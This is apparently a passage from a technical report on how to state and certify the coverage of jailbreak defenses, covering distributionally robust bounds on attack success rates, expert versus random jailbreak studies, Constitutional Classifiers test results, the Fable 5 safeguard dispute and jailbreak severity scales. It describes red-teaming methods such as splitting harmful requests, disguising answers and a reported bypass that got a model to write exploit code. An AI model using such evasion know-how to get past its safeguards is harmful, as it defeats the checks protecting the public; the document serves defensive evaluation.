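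A small certificate is still useful. Chen and colleagues recommend using their bounds alongside attacks by human testers, monitoring and access controls. Unlike those other layers, a proved layer is guaranteed to hold against future attacks within its set. Adaptive attackers broke most of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested, but no new search algorithm can break erase-and-check within its set. The provider therefore doesn't need to test new ways to find short suffixes and can spend its testing budget on other attacks.

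The theorem holds for any distribution of harmful prompts, including existing jailbreaks, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how many of those prompts the filter flags. If a filter flags 70% of a collection of role-play jailbreaks, erase-and-check will flag at least 70% of them after an attacker adds any suffix of up to $d$ tokens. The other 30% get through without a suffix, and only a better filter or another layer of defense can stop them. Improving the filter extends the guarantee to more prompts without a new proof.

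## Would a distributionally robust guarantee be more honest?

The certificates with the most rigorous proofs cover few of the jailbreaks that people use. An attack success rate can cover many more kinds, but only in the proportions that the testers happened to choose. A guarantee based on distributionally robust optimization (DRO) would fall between these two. It would give an upper bound on the average success rate for every mix of attacks in a stated range.

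Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, credit Herbert Scarf with pioneering the approach in 1958. Scarf studied newsvendors, sellers who have to order stock when they know only the mean and variance of demand. In the notation used here for jailbreak defenses, the general problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,a)\big]$$

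$Q$ is a distribution of attacks, and the ambiguity set $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution the guarantee has to cover. The inner maximum is the highest average loss $L$ under any distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$, and the outer minimum is taken over the parameters $\theta$ to make that worst case as small as possible. Once a defense exists, $\theta$ is fixed and only the inner maximum matters. If $L$ is 1 when an attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, this maximum is the highest attack success rate under any distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$.

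If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the test distribution $P$, the DRO guarantee is the ordinary attack success rate. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution over the declared attack set $U$, an attacker can put all the probability on the most effective attack, and the guarantee is the worst-case failure rate. A DRO guarantee adds information beyond these two rates only if a set between these extremes describes real attackers.

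### Capping how common an attack can become

The simplest ambiguity set limits how much more common any attack may become than it was in the test:

$$\mathcal{Q}_m=\{Q : Q(a)\le m\,P(a)\ \text{for every attack } a\}$$

Statisticians call $Q(a)/P(a)$ a density ratio, and $m$ is the cap on it. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) explains that finding the worst mix takes only sorting the attacks by loss. The attack with the highest loss gets the largest share allowed, then the attack with the next-highest loss does, and so on until the shares add up to 100%.

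In the earlier example, families A, B and C made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the test and succeeded 2%, 10% and 40% of the time. With a cap of 4, the worst mix is:

| Attack family | Share of the test | Largest share allowed | Share of the worst mix | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5% | 20% | 20% | 8.0 points |
| B | 15% | 60% | 60% | 6.0 points |
| A | 80% | 100% | 20% | 0.4 points |

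The worst average is 14.4%, nearly three times the 5.1% in the original test. It is also the average over the worst quarter of that test, which consists of all of C, all of B and a sixteenth of A. Financial analysts call this kind of tail average the conditional value at risk (CVaR). *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) expresses CVaR at level $\alpha$ as the worst average under any reweighting in which no probability exceeds $1/(1-\alpha)$ times its original value. A level of 75% therefore gives the cap of 4.

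A cap can also protect groups that nobody has named. *Just Train Twice* (2021) points out that the CVaR loss is an upper bound on the loss of any unknown group, if the level matches the size of the smallest group. For example, a cap of 20 covers every kind of attack, named or not, that makes up at least 5% of the test.

The result depends on whether the cap applies to families or to individual attempts. Reweighting families leaves C's success rate at 40%, because each family keeps its original mix of prompts. An attacker who can tell which prompts work can also drop the failures inside each family. If each attempt may become up to $m$ times as common, the average success rate can rise to $m$ times 5.1%, up to 100%.

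| Cap | Worst average if families shift | Highest average if individual attempts shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 8.2% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 14.4% | 20.4% |
| 10 | 25.0% | 51.0% |
| 20 | 40.0% | 100% |

### Any mixture of named groups

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, avoid choosing a cap. They worry that a general set around the training data can produce overly pessimistic models, which prepare for implausible distributions. Instead, they name the groups in advance and allow any mixture of them:

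$$\mathcal{Q}=\Big\{\sum_{g} q_g P_g\Big\},\qquad \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]=\max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[L]$$

$P_g$ is the distribution of examples within group $g$, and the shares $q_g$ can be anything that adds up to 100%. A weighted average can't exceed its largest component, so no mixture is worse than the worst single group. For the three attack families, the worst case is 40%, however many prompts from each family the testers used.

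In one of their examples, they trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where waterbirds usually appeared over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. After ordinary training, the network correctly classified 97.3% of new images overall but only 60.0% in its worst group. Similarly, a defense could score well on average in a jailbreak test with a few prompts from an unusual family, even if it often failed on that family.

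Under this version, called group DRO, the testers no longer control each group's share. But they still choose the groups, and the distribution inside each group stays fixed. If attackers start using only the best prompts from family C, the 40% no longer holds.

### Putting a price on distance

Both of these sets only reweight attacks that the testers already have. A Wasserstein set also allows the attacks themselves to change. Kuhn and colleagues compare two distributions to two piles of sand. The distance between the piles is the least total work needed to reshape one into the other, where the work of moving each unit of sand depends on where it starts and ends. The Wasserstein set contains every distribution within distance $r$ of $P$.

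Suppose that B is one step away from A, C is one step further on, and the attackers' budget is 0.2 steps per attack on average. Moving an attack from B to C raises its success rate by 30 points. Moving one from A to C raises it by 38 points but takes two steps, so the gain is 19 points per step. To produce the worst mix, the attackers therefore move all of B to C, which uses 0.15 of the 0.2 steps, and use the rest to move 2.5% of all attacks from A to C. The average success rate rises to 10.55%.

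With real inputs, nobody can list all the possible moves. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace the fixed budget with a price. Starting from an attack $a_0$, the attacker looks for the attack $a$ with the largest gain after paying for the distance:

$$\phi_\gamma(a_0)=\max_a\ \big\{L(\theta,a)-\gamma\,c(a,a_0)\big\}$$

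Here $c$ is the distance and $\gamma$ is the price per unit. Ben-Tal and colleagues' globalized robust counterpart, which lets the permitted loss rise with distance, involves the same subtraction. The price and the budget are linked by

$$\max_{W(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]=\min_{\gamma\ge0}\big\{\gamma r+\mathbb{E}_{P}[\phi_\gamma]\big\}$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance. Any price gives a valid ceiling, and the best price gives the exact answer. In the example, let the price be 20 points per step. Attacks from B gain by moving to C, since 40 minus 20 is more than 10, but attacks from A do better by staying put. The average of $\phi_\gamma$ is 6.6%, and adding the price times the budget gives a ceiling of 10.6%. A price of 19 gives exactly 10.55%.

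Sinha and colleagues turn this into a certificate for new data by sampling $n$ examples. With probability at least $1-e^{-t}$,

$$\max_{W(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]\ \le\ \gamma r+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(a_i)+\varepsilon_n(t)$$

The last term allows for an unlucky sample. The bound is valid only if the search for each $\phi_\gamma$ finds the true maximum. If the loss changes smoothly and the penalty $\gamma$ for moving an input is high enough, the attacker's objective has a single peak, which a simple uphill search will find. In ordinary adversarial training, the inner search has no such guarantee. But a high penalty also means that attackers can't move far. At lower penalties there may be many peaks, and the method becomes a heuristic like the others.

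The experiments fit this description. On images of handwritten digits, the method matched or beat other adversarial training methods against changes too small to notice, but did worse than some of them against large ones. The plotted certificates leave out $\varepsilon_n(t)$, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the full bounds may be too large for practical use where security is critical.

### Random draws and an expert's choices

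The FAR.AI study by Timm and colleagues can show how large a shift to expect. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, a ratio of about 12.2. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 46.2% and 1.8%, the ratio is about 25.7. (Allowing for chance in the random samples, the ratios could be roughly 10 to 16 for Grok and 16 to 41 for Gemini.)

These ratios are calculated from the published counts and don't appear in the study. They matter because anyone who stays under a cap of $m$ can have a success share at most $m$ times the random one. The table shows the ceilings that a provider could have derived from the random sample alone. For the two models with no successes, the ceilings are multiples of the 95% upper limit of 0.3%.

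| Cap | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 32% | 9% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 63% | 18% | 3.0% |
| 12.2 | 77% | 22% | 3.7% |
| 25.7 | 100% | 46% | 7.7% |
| 334 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The expert's actual share | 77% | 46% | 0% |

If a provider had promised a ceiling of 63% for Grok, assuming that no combination would become more than ten times as common, the promise would have been wrong as soon as the expert started work, because that assumption would have failed. For the two stronger models, the ceiling remains fairly low at the caps the expert's results would suggest, but it is uninformative above a cap of about 330. Keeping the ceiling at 0.3% with a cap of 12.2 would require about 12,200 random draws without a success.

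The expert's real density ratio was probably much higher than 12 or 26. Those figures come only from outcomes, so they are the lowest caps that could explain the results. Timm and colleagues report that the expert repeatedly used a small group of effective techniques and left out those that seemed weak. Suppose the random draws had included each optional technique half the time. Someone who always used five particular techniques and never used another five would make each of the remaining combinations 1,024 times as common as in the random draws. The expert also didn't tailor the attacks to any one model or domain, and an attacker who did could shift the mix further.

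Group DRO would not have covered the expert either. Both samples were spread about evenly over the 23 core strategies, the techniques that carry the harmful request. If each strategy is a group, the groups' shares hardly changed, while Grok's failure rate rose twelvefold. The shift therefore happened within the groups, and group DRO assumes that the distribution within each group stays fixed.

Even so, group DRO can strengthen the conclusion drawn from the zeros. The 0.3% limit for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol assumes that the 23 strategies are used in equal shares. But no mix can do worse than its worst strategy, so the 6.7% limit for a single strategy also applies to every mix, as long as attackers still pick the remaining techniques at random.

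### What the cap adds to a success rate

An ordinary attack success rate is equivalent to a DRO guarantee with a cap of 1. A provider that uses it to describe future attacks assumes, usually without saying so, that attackers will keep to the testers' mix of attack families. With a cap of 4, the provider must state how far the mix may shift and report a number for that shift. In this respect, "at most 14.4% if no family becomes more than four times as common" is more honest than "5.1%", although both come from the same test.

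The choice can change which defense looks better. Suppose a second defense fails 8% of the time against each of the three families. Its average failure rate is worse than the first defense's, 8% against 5.1%. But its rate stays at 8% whatever the mix of families, while the first defense's rises to 8.2% with a cap of only 2. The second defense is therefore the better choice for anyone who expects attackers to notice family C.

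People can also check whether the condition still holds, whereas a bare success rate gives them no condition to check. If family C grows from 5% to 25% of the attacks that a provider detects, its share has risen fivefold and a guarantee with a cap of 4 no longer applies. The check is imperfect because the attacks that a provider fails to detect are often the successful ones, and their share may be growing without the provider noticing.

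A DRO ceiling also takes little extra work once the testers have published results by family, because readers can sort the families and calculate the worst mix for any cap they think realistic.

### Attacks that the testers never tried

Under a density-ratio cap, an attack that had no chance of appearing in the test has zero probability in every mix, since any multiple of zero is zero. A provider that tested only present-tense requests could set a cap of 1,000 and still have no guarantee for past-tense requests. Kuhn and colleagues describe the same restriction for sets based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much two distributions differ. The restriction also applies to mixtures of named groups, because they contain only the listed groups.

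This is a serious limitation for jailbreaks, where many of the worst failures have come from attacks missing from both training and tests. One remedy is to use a set based on total variation distance, which can let a limited share of the attacks be anything at all. With a limit of 10%, the worst mix moves ten percentage points from family A to some unknown attack that always works, and the average attack success rate rises from 5.1% to 14.9%.

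That calculation doesn't require knowing the new attack or measuring the distance between prompts. But the ceiling can never be below 10%, even for a defense that withstood every attack in the test. In that case, the result depends entirely on the provider's guess about how many attacks will be new.

Wasserstein sets can include new attacks without assuming that they always succeed, which is why Sinha and colleagues prefer them when the data may change in kind. But someone has to specify how far a new prompt is from the old ones, and no known measure of that distance predicts well whether a jailbreak will work. For a loss with no sudden jumps, Kuhn and colleagues give a ceiling equal to the average loss plus the radius times the fastest rate at which the loss can change with distance. Suppose a measure based on meaning puts a request and its past-tense version only 0.05 apart, and the failure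 rate rises from 1% to 57% between them, as it did for GPT-4o in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests. The rate of change is then at least 1,120 percentage points per unit of distance, so a radius of just 0.05 puts the ceiling at 57% or more.

The method also needs a smooth loss, but text changes one token at a time. A developer could calculate the certificate on embeddings, but it would mostly cover inputs that don't correspond to any text. On actual text, the certificate would require the true maximum over an enormous number of prompts. A search that stops early gives too low a value for $\phi_\gamma$, so the resulting ceiling may be false.

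### Who decides how far attackers can move?

The mathematics doesn't determine the cap or the radius. In many applications, the planner's data are a sample from one fixed distribution, so the ambiguity set can shrink as the sample grows. Kuhn and colleagues note that the problem eventually reduces to ordinary optimization under the true distribution. Attacks don't come from a fixed distribution, so more testing can't determine how large the set should be.

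There is little expert guidance on the choice. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) gives no precise recommendation for which measure of difference to use, and says it is challenging to work out exactly how small a subpopulation a set of a given size protects. A provider that wants an attractive figure could choose a cap of 2 and truthfully report 8.2%. The expert's results on Grok and Gemini are some evidence that caps below 10 are too low, but they come from one person and two models.

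A deeper problem is that attackers choose what to send after the provider has fixed the defense and published the cap. An attacker who always sends the same attack puts all the probability on that attack, which satisfies the cap only if it made up at least $1/m$ of the test. Someone who uses only family C is outside the set for any cap below 20. Someone who sends only one of the 100 million combinations in the FAR.AI study could be outside it for any cap below about 100 million.

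Raising the cap until it covers such attackers turns the guarantee back into a worst-case guarantee. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) describes CVaR as ranging from the average loss to the highest loss, ignoring events with zero probability. At the highest loss, DRO adds nothing to the worst-case failure rate, and it still leaves out attacks missing from the test.

A provider might answer that few of its attackers are so capable. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* includes a set that fits this case, in which only a small, fixed share of the probability can move. If nine in ten attacks keep the tested mix and the rest follow the worst mix under a cap of 4, the average success rate is 6.0%. If the rest all come from family C, it is 8.6%.

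Those figures would help estimate how much abuse a large service will face, but they are much less useful for preventing help with a chemical weapon, where a single success could do most of the harm. For that purpose, the 40% for family C is a better summary of the same test.

### Does effort keep attackers within the set?

The best reply to this objection is that attackers can't switch to any attack they like, because finding a good jailbreak takes skill, time and money. The penalty form was designed to account for this effort. If $c$ measures the effort of switching attacks, a provider doesn't need a measure of distance between prompts, and a high penalty keeps most attackers near the attacks they already know.

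Cost estimates support this only in part. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one universal jailbreak by random search costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two stronger models, they estimate more than $14,200, which would deter many people.

But an attacker pays these costs only once. Someone who spends $278 to find a universal jailbreak and then uses it for 1,000 requests has paid about 28 cents per request, and even $14,200 comes to only $14.20 per request. The penalty form counts the full cost again for every attack that moves, so it overestimates how well discovery costs will keep the mix of attacks from changing.

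Effort is a better limit when attackers have to repeat it. Some attacks need a new search for every request. A provider can also make other attackers repeat their effort by blocking jailbreaks soon after they appear and suspending the accounts that use them. Under those conditions, it is reasonable to model each attack as taking a certain amount of effort, which a provider could estimate by hiring people to attack the system and recording how long each success takes.

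A single figure for the computation an attack requires would not suit every kind of harm, however. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured the computation needed to attack Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a small model with extra safety training. The amount varied about fivefold between categories, with harassment and bullying requiring the most and cybercrime the least. The paper suggests that uneven training data caused this variation, since some categories of harm get more than three times as much coverage as others. The difficulty of eliciting harassment does not stop an attacker who wants help with cybercrime, so a guarantee based on the average could badly overstate the defense where it is weakest.

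### Training against the worst mix

Researchers have begun to use DRO in safety training, as in Zhang and Birrell's adversarial training, but training against a worst-case distribution is different from certifying a finished defense. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) applies DRO to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. *GUARD-SLM* (2026), a defense for small models, describes DRO-based jailbreak defenses as often expensive to retrain and harmful to a model's usefulness. This is weak evidence of these drawbacks because it is a single sentence about other people's work.

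Distributional Adversarial Training has a similar name to DRO but a different goal. It averages over prompts from a diffusion model and searches for the worst small change to each one. The search never shifts weight from one kind of prompt to another, whereas an attacker would switch to whichever kind worked. Hu and colleagues concentrate on prompts that are likely to accompany a harmful answer in natural text, because they consider very unlikely triggers less informative. This is a sensible use of limited training compute, but DRO would give a rare kind of prompt more weight if the model kept failing on it.

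Training on the worst group doesn't guarantee good results on new examples from that group. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognize hair color in photographs of celebrities, with blond men as the smallest group. Ordinary training and group DRO both reached almost perfect accuracy on every group of training images, since a large network can memorize them. On new images, both had a worst-group accuracy of only 41.1%. Group DRO helped only after the team added strong regularization, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Its worst-group accuracy on new images then rose to 86.7%, compared with 37.8% for ordinary training with the same regularization.

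Even then, training accuracy was least reliable for small groups. In the bird experiment with strong regularization, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images in the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower in the largest. A jailbreak defense may have seen only a few dozen examples of a rare attack family, so its training results for that family are weak evidence of how it will handle new attacks of the same kind. Testers need new samples from every family and must allow for chance error in each.

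No published jailbreak defense appears to report a DRO certificate for its failure rate. Group DRO, at least, wouldn't require too much testing. If 300 random draws from each of the 23 core strategies, or 6,900 in total, produced no successes, we could say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of draws are universal jailbreaks, for any mix of the strategies. But this bound would hold only if attackers chose the other techniques at random, and the expert succeeded against Grok and Gemini by choosing them deliberately.

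## How should a defense state what it covers?

A company that releases a model has to describe its jailbreak defense to customers, governments and researchers who can't inspect it. Anthropic, for example, guards its Claude models with Constitutional Classifiers. It has published two technical papers on them, the results of a public contest and, for a model released in June 2026, a list of the harms that the classifiers should block.

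### From written rules to a trained guard

The written rules behind these guards, which Anthropic calls a "constitution", sort content into permitted and forbidden categories. In the example in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the permitted categories include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. The forbidden ones include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production.

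To turn the rules into training data, Anthropic had a model without safety training write requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic then translated these texts, paraphrased them and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes. A model given descriptions of known techniques also wrote new attacks, including some spanning many turns. Anthropic included harmless requests from contractors in the training mix to reduce false alarms.

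The constitution determines which content the guard learns to block, and the rewriting determines which disguises it is trained on. Adding a rule to the constitution extends the range of content but not the range of disguises. The paper outlines both steps but omits some details for security reasons.

Anthropic's main claim is about universal jailbreaks. A novice trying to make a weapon would need detailed answers to many questions and couldn't tell which were wrong, so an attack that works only occasionally would be of limited use. Anthropic's first contest counted an attack as universal only if it got answers to all ten questions, although the paper's definition requires answers to only the "vast majority" of queries in a domain.

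This goal disappointed the programmer Simon Willison, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. The paper partly addresses his concern by reporting how close the attackers came, which readers could not learn from the statement that no universal jailbreak was found. Nine of the 113 submissions got answers to more than six questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give, but none got fully detailed answers to more than five.

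### Several systems with one name

The published results belong to five different versions of the defense.

| Version | Attacks | Result | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak | About 44% |
| Improved version | 10,000 computer-generated prompts | 4.4% succeeded | 0.38 points more than without guards |
| Public demo, February 2025 | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak | – |
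| Two-stage version | 569,000 attempts in a bounty program | None in the program, some outside it | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 attempts, about 1,700 hours | No universal jailbreak | 0.05% |

In Anthropic's 2025 paper, the thousands of hours of human testing and the low refusal rate come from different systems. The prototype that withstood the human attackers refused almost half of ordinary traffic, too much for it to be deployed. The improved version was practical, but it was tested only with automated attacks.

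The demo had one, two or four successful attacks, depending on the success rule. According to Anthropic, nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, and four participants did so in the last two. Anthropic counted one of the four attacks as universal and called another borderline because the attacker had to supply parts of the last answer. Attacking the demo was also easier in some ways than a real attack, because participants got quick feedback from an automated grader and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

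Further testing revealed two weaknesses in the older design, which checked prompts and answers separately. Attackers could split a harmful request across a longer text, or have the model disguise its answer to look harmless on its own. The newer classifiers check each answer together with the conversation that led to it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that people then found high-risk vulnerabilities less often, with one in 198,000 attempts against the production version compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. It counts a vulnerability as high-risk if the attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions.

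This is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments partway through the series of tests.

The comparison of refusal rates also depends on the baseline. The paper compares the production version's 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, a reduction of almost nine-tenths. But in the paper's own results, the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, and from that baseline the reduction is about a third.

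The two-stage version is the clearest example of how a claim based on a search can mislead. Participants in the bounty program found no universal jailbreak, but according to a footnote, experts working outside the program did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Reporting "no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts" would therefore have misled readers about the defense, even though it was true of the program.

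### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with guard classifiers meant to block dangerous help with hacking. Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners. On June 12, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

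Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way past the safeguards. Their technique led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Bove (2026) reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also confirmed the change.

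Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. In its tests, weaker models including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* notes that Anthropic had already called the jailbreak "narrow" on the day of the restrictions.

The Amazon technique breached the defense if the declared set was everything the guards were configured to block, but not if it was only the most dangerous kinds of help. Anthropic takes the second view. It says that the guards deliberately block some probably harmless requests as a "safety margin", and that the technique unblocked only requests in that margin.

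The detailed list separating the margin from the core came out after the breach, when Anthropic had a strong stake in where the line was drawn. A list published on June 9 might not have changed the government's decision, but both sides could have used it to check the Amazon report.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also raises more false alarms in routine coding. That figure covers only one technique, and a variation on it might get through more often. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, agreed that the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". That judgment comes without an attack set, a budget or a failure rate, so outsiders can't check it.

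### Covered harms, but which attacks?

Once Fable 5 was back, Anthropic set out in a separate post what its cybersecurity classifiers should block, in four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the guards should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
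| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow much of it, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analyzing logs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

According to the post, these classifiers also don't cover fraud without malware, cheating in games, web scraping or general financial crime, although other classifiers cover some of these. Anthropic doesn't try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, because it publishes Claude's system prompts itself.

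With a safety margin, an attack that only just gets past the guards is likely to reach something harmless, and has to get further past them to reach something dangerous. Ben-Tal and colleagues had a similar aim when they let the permitted loss rise gradually outside the uncertainty set. A larger margin also makes the model refuse more of its customers' legitimate security work. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

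One boundary in the list can change even if Anthropic changes nothing about Fable 5. Finding a software flaw counts as high-risk only if other widely available models can't easily find it, so the declared set shrinks as those models improve. A reader therefore needs to know the date of the comparison.

The list is far more precise than a promise to block "harmful cyber use", but it specifies only the harmful goals ($g$ in the earlier notation) and not the attacks ($a$) that the defense covers. A reader who finds ransomware on the list still doesn't know whether the guards recognize a request for it in isiZulu, in the fortieth message of a conversation, or in pieces spread through a large program.

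If the list covers every possible disguise, the claim is almost certainly false, since Anthropic itself says full robustness is probably impossible for any model. If it covers only some disguises, readers can't tell which ones. Without a stated limit on attacks or a failure rate, "intended to block" describes a goal, and a successful jailbreak neither confirms nor refutes it.

A defense's statement of coverage should start with the harms it is meant to prevent, because attackers choose their own methods and the public cares about what they obtain. A statement that listed only methods could omit the one an attacker uses. It could also count an attack as successful when the model gave only harmless help. The statement should also list the attacks that testers tried and how often each kind worked.

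### Grading a jailbreak after someone finds it

The same post proposes a draft scale for jailbreaks that people discover. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, for information only, to CJS-4, critical, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. It combines scores on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
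- Breadth is how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The four scores add up to a provisional level, which the graders may raise but not lower. They might raise it if, for example, no quick fix exists or the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another. If the capability gain is zero, the grading stops at CJS-0.

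Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw at that time, so a jailbreak that led a model to find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The score on the fourth axis, discoverability, can also change. A technique can score zero while its finder keeps it secret, but it gets the full score once someone posts it online.

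By this logic, the Amazon technique might rate only CJS-0, since weaker models could do the same things. But Anthropic both ran those tests and drafted the scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, welcome the scale but note that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models and have an incentive to understate their severity. They want published criteria detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and a right of appeal to someone independent.

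In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own system for grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

Both scales grade breaches that someone has already found, and they can help a provider and a government agree on how urgently to respond. They can't grade a new defense with no known jailbreaks, whether it is excellent or nobody has attacked it yet. A threat model states what a defense covers before anyone finds a breach, but a severity scale could help define what counts as a successful attack in that statement. For example, "Sixty experts found nothing above CJS-1 in 2,400 hours" is easier to interpret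 than "no serious jailbreaks".

### From test results to a claim about safety

A success rate describes the result of an experiment, but a provider usually wants to draw a broader conclusion, such as that releasing the model won't help anyone make a chemical weapon. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Forum's members first test whether a model has dangerous abilities. If it does, they add safeguards, test these separately and together, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Some developers have begun to document that judgment in a form inspired by safety cases, which are written arguments, common in other industries, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

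The value of a safety case is that it sets out every step between the evidence and the claim, so that a critic can attack the weakest one. For Constitutional Classifiers, the argument would need at least these steps:

1. A novice can't make the weapon without detailed answers to most of the questions involved.
2. The test questions resemble the ones that a novice would need to ask.
3. The people who attacked the system were at least as capable as real attackers.
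4. The grader recognized dangerous answers.
5. The system that customers use is the system that people attacked.

There are published reasons to doubt several of them. The fifth failed for the prototype, which was too restrictive to deploy. The third failed for the two-stage version, since experts outside the program succeeded where its participants hadn't. The fourth is in doubt because, according to the 2025 paper, people often scored well by submitting long, padded answers or by making the question more innocent. That suggests the grader scored some successes too high, which would make the results look worse than they were.

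*Constitutional Classifiers* also tries to connect the test results to the risk of a weapon, using a simple model of a multi-step process. In the model, attackers have a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on the most successful participant. If the steps are independent and all require a detailed answer, an attacker gets through 10 steps 0.6% of the time and 20 steps 0.004% of the time.

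Nearly all of that reduction comes from assuming that success on each step is independent. If an attack that works on one step also works on the others, the chance stays at 60% however many steps there are. Attackers can also try again after a failure, or look up the missing step elsewhere. Anthropic describes the model as illustrative. A safety case that relied on it would need evidence that successes on different questions are close to independent.

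Outside evaluators supply some of the missing information. Gray Swan has run its tests for chemical and biological misuse on 54 models, using both single messages and conversations. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. Its adversarial test uses common techniques, so it is better evidence about casual attackers than about skilled ones. FAR.AI has paired its leaderboard with a "Minimal Standard", which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes as a floor built from defenses developers already use.

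Companies' safety frameworks are often less specific. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five large developers had published fuller frameworks, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits.

### A statement that readers can check

A useful statement of coverage would specify everything that can change what a success rate means. The table does this for an invented guard classifier that protects a chatbot against requests for help with chemical weapons. The middle column describes the same defense the way many announcements do.

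| Item | Vague version | Exact version |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Dangerous requests | Help with making, buying or releasing 30 listed chemicals, tested with 40 questions from an outside laboratory |
| Channels | All conversations | Typed messages and text files in 12 listed languages |
| Permitted changes | All known jailbreaks | Up to three techniques at once from a catalog of 40, over at most ten turns |
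| Attacker's knowledge and budget | Skilled attackers | Knows the guard's rules but not its parameters, and makes up to 50 attempts per question |
| Success rule | Harmful output | At least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The judge misses at most 10% of successes, and people confirm those it reports |
| Type of evidence | Extensive red-teaming | 3,000 random pairs of a question and an attack, 375 from each of eight attack families, and a 2,400-hour search by 60 outside experts |
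| Result and confidence | Blocks 99.6% of attacks | 12 pairs succeeded (0.4%). With 95% confidence, the rate is at most 0.8% for this mix, and at most 5.9% for any mix of the eight families. The experts' best attack worked on 11 of the 40 questions |
| Decline outside the set | Generalizes to new attacks | 2% at 20 turns, 9% at 40 turns, 5% in six other languages |
| Harmless requests refused | Minimal effect on users | 0.06% of all traffic, 4% of questions from chemistry students |
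| Exclusions | None given | Images, audio, retrieved web pages, retrained copies of the model, requests split between accounts |
| Expiry | None given | After six months, or sooner if the provider changes the model or the guard, or if anyone finds an attack that works on 30 of the 40 questions |

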